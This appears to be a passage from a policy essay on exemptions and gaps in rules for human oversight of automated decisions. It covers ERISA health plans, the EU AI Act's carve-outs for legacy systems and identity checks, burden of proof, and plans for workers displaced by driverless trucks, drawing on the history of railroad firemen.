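The statute does have an exception that is unrelated to risk. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. A federal benefits law, ERISA, generally keeps state insurance rules away from such plans, and KFF reports that they cover most workers with employer coverage. Two Californians with the same illness, doctor and claims software can therefore have different rights because of how their employers finance their insurance. The 90,000-pound line in the 1937 diesel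 agreement had similarly little to do with safety. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), a review of a law article by Jennifer Oliva, adds that ERISA also gives patients notoriously limited remedies, so people outside the state law's reach have little to fall back on.

Voluntary pledges could cover those plans, but an insurer can leave a pledge when it becomes expensive, which is when patients need it. In 2025 many insurers pledged to have medical professionals review denials that depend on clinical questions. Less than a year later, some chose not to sign the updated pledge, according to *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026).

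The AI Act contains several exemptions, and each works differently:

- **Products under other safety laws.** The Commission may relax Article 14 where such a law provides an "equivalent or higher level of protection". This resembles the "as safe or safer" test in the American train crew rule, but the Commission compares legal requirements, while a railroad has to compare the risks of two actual operations. The power does not extend to Article 26, so deployers would still have to assign people.
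- **Older systems.** Systems on the market before the start date escape the requirements until someone significantly changes their design. New copies of an unchanged model escape too. Developers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then to avoid redesigns, including redesigns that would make a system safer. For systems meant for public authorities the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.
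- **Two-person identity checks.** Police, border and asylum authorities can skip the second check where national or EU law considers it "disproportionate". The article does not require a government to show that one person is accurate enough, although a wrong match by the police can lead to an arrest.

New rules that would impose sudden costs often exempt older systems, and the train crew rule does too. But that rule still requires short lines to have operating rules and an alerter. The AI Act sets no comparable conditions and exempts an older system for its age alone, even if nobody has ever measured its errors.

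A law can also put the burden of proof on people who cannot meet it because they do not hold the data. A rejected applicant, for example, cannot show that a hiring system was badly overseen, because only the employer has the logs. The employer can show how the system was overseen at modest cost, so a workable rule would make the employer prove that its oversight works and make the regulator publish what counts as proof. Publishing this early helps both sides. The European standards are late, so a company that wants to comply in good time still has little to measure itself against.

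### Plan for the workers

Jobs played almost no part in the debates over the AI Act's oversight rules, and they should rarely matter in such debates. Oversight is usually an extra task for someone who already has a job, so ending it would put few people out of work. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, but that duty protects the people the software evaluates, not those it replaces.

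In the insurance example, nine reviewers handled 200,000 decisions. Doctors who lost such posts could usually find other work, and the state's patients would not notice. But if an insurer relies on software for the analysis and keeps a few doctors only to sign, those doctors could lose skill, as doctors did in the Polish colonoscopy study. Arizona's law requires a provider to review a claim independently before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). This partly addresses the risk, because reviewers who have to reach their own conclusions keep practicing.

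Most of the jobs at stake are in trucking. The unions' estimate of a quarter of a million is partisan, and companies would replace drivers over many years, beginning with long highway trips. Still, the potential job losses are why a bill about safety also required a report on employment. Combining the two in one bill has a drawback. If regulators had found the trucks safe without an operator, the same report would have documented the job losses, and legislators would have had a strong reason to keep the operator to protect jobs while citing safety. The railroads were in that position for 26 years, from the 1937 agreement to the 1963 award.

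A legislature can decide whether a post is needed for safety separately from how to compensate the worker who holds it. The presidential commission's 1962 terms for a dismissed fireman with five years' service added up to 1.8 years' pay. By that measure, keeping an unneeded operator for two years costs his employer more than compensating him would have. The comparison leaves out the pension rights and self-respect that go with a job, and compensation does nothing for a young person who would have become a driver. But a worker with guaranteed compensation has less reason to fight a fair test of whether his post is needed. Board 282 came close to this approach when it combined a firm condition on dead-man controls with separate terms for the men.

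Compensation would also have protected drivers against lower pay, which the truck bill did not address. The bill would have guaranteed a person in the truck, but a company might have argued that watching is easier than driving and paid the operator less. After vetoing the bill, Newsom told the state's labor agency to work with the industry and unions on ways to soften the effect on employment. It was reasonable to give the agency that task, but he provided no money for the drivers with it.

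A plan for workers also has to include those who will still be needed. Self-driving trucks would probably cover highways first and leave city streets and loading docks to human drivers, many of whom now gain experience on long highway runs. The railroads lost a similar source of training when they removed firemen, so before allowing driverless trucks, a state could ask carriers how they plan to train the drivers they expect to keep.
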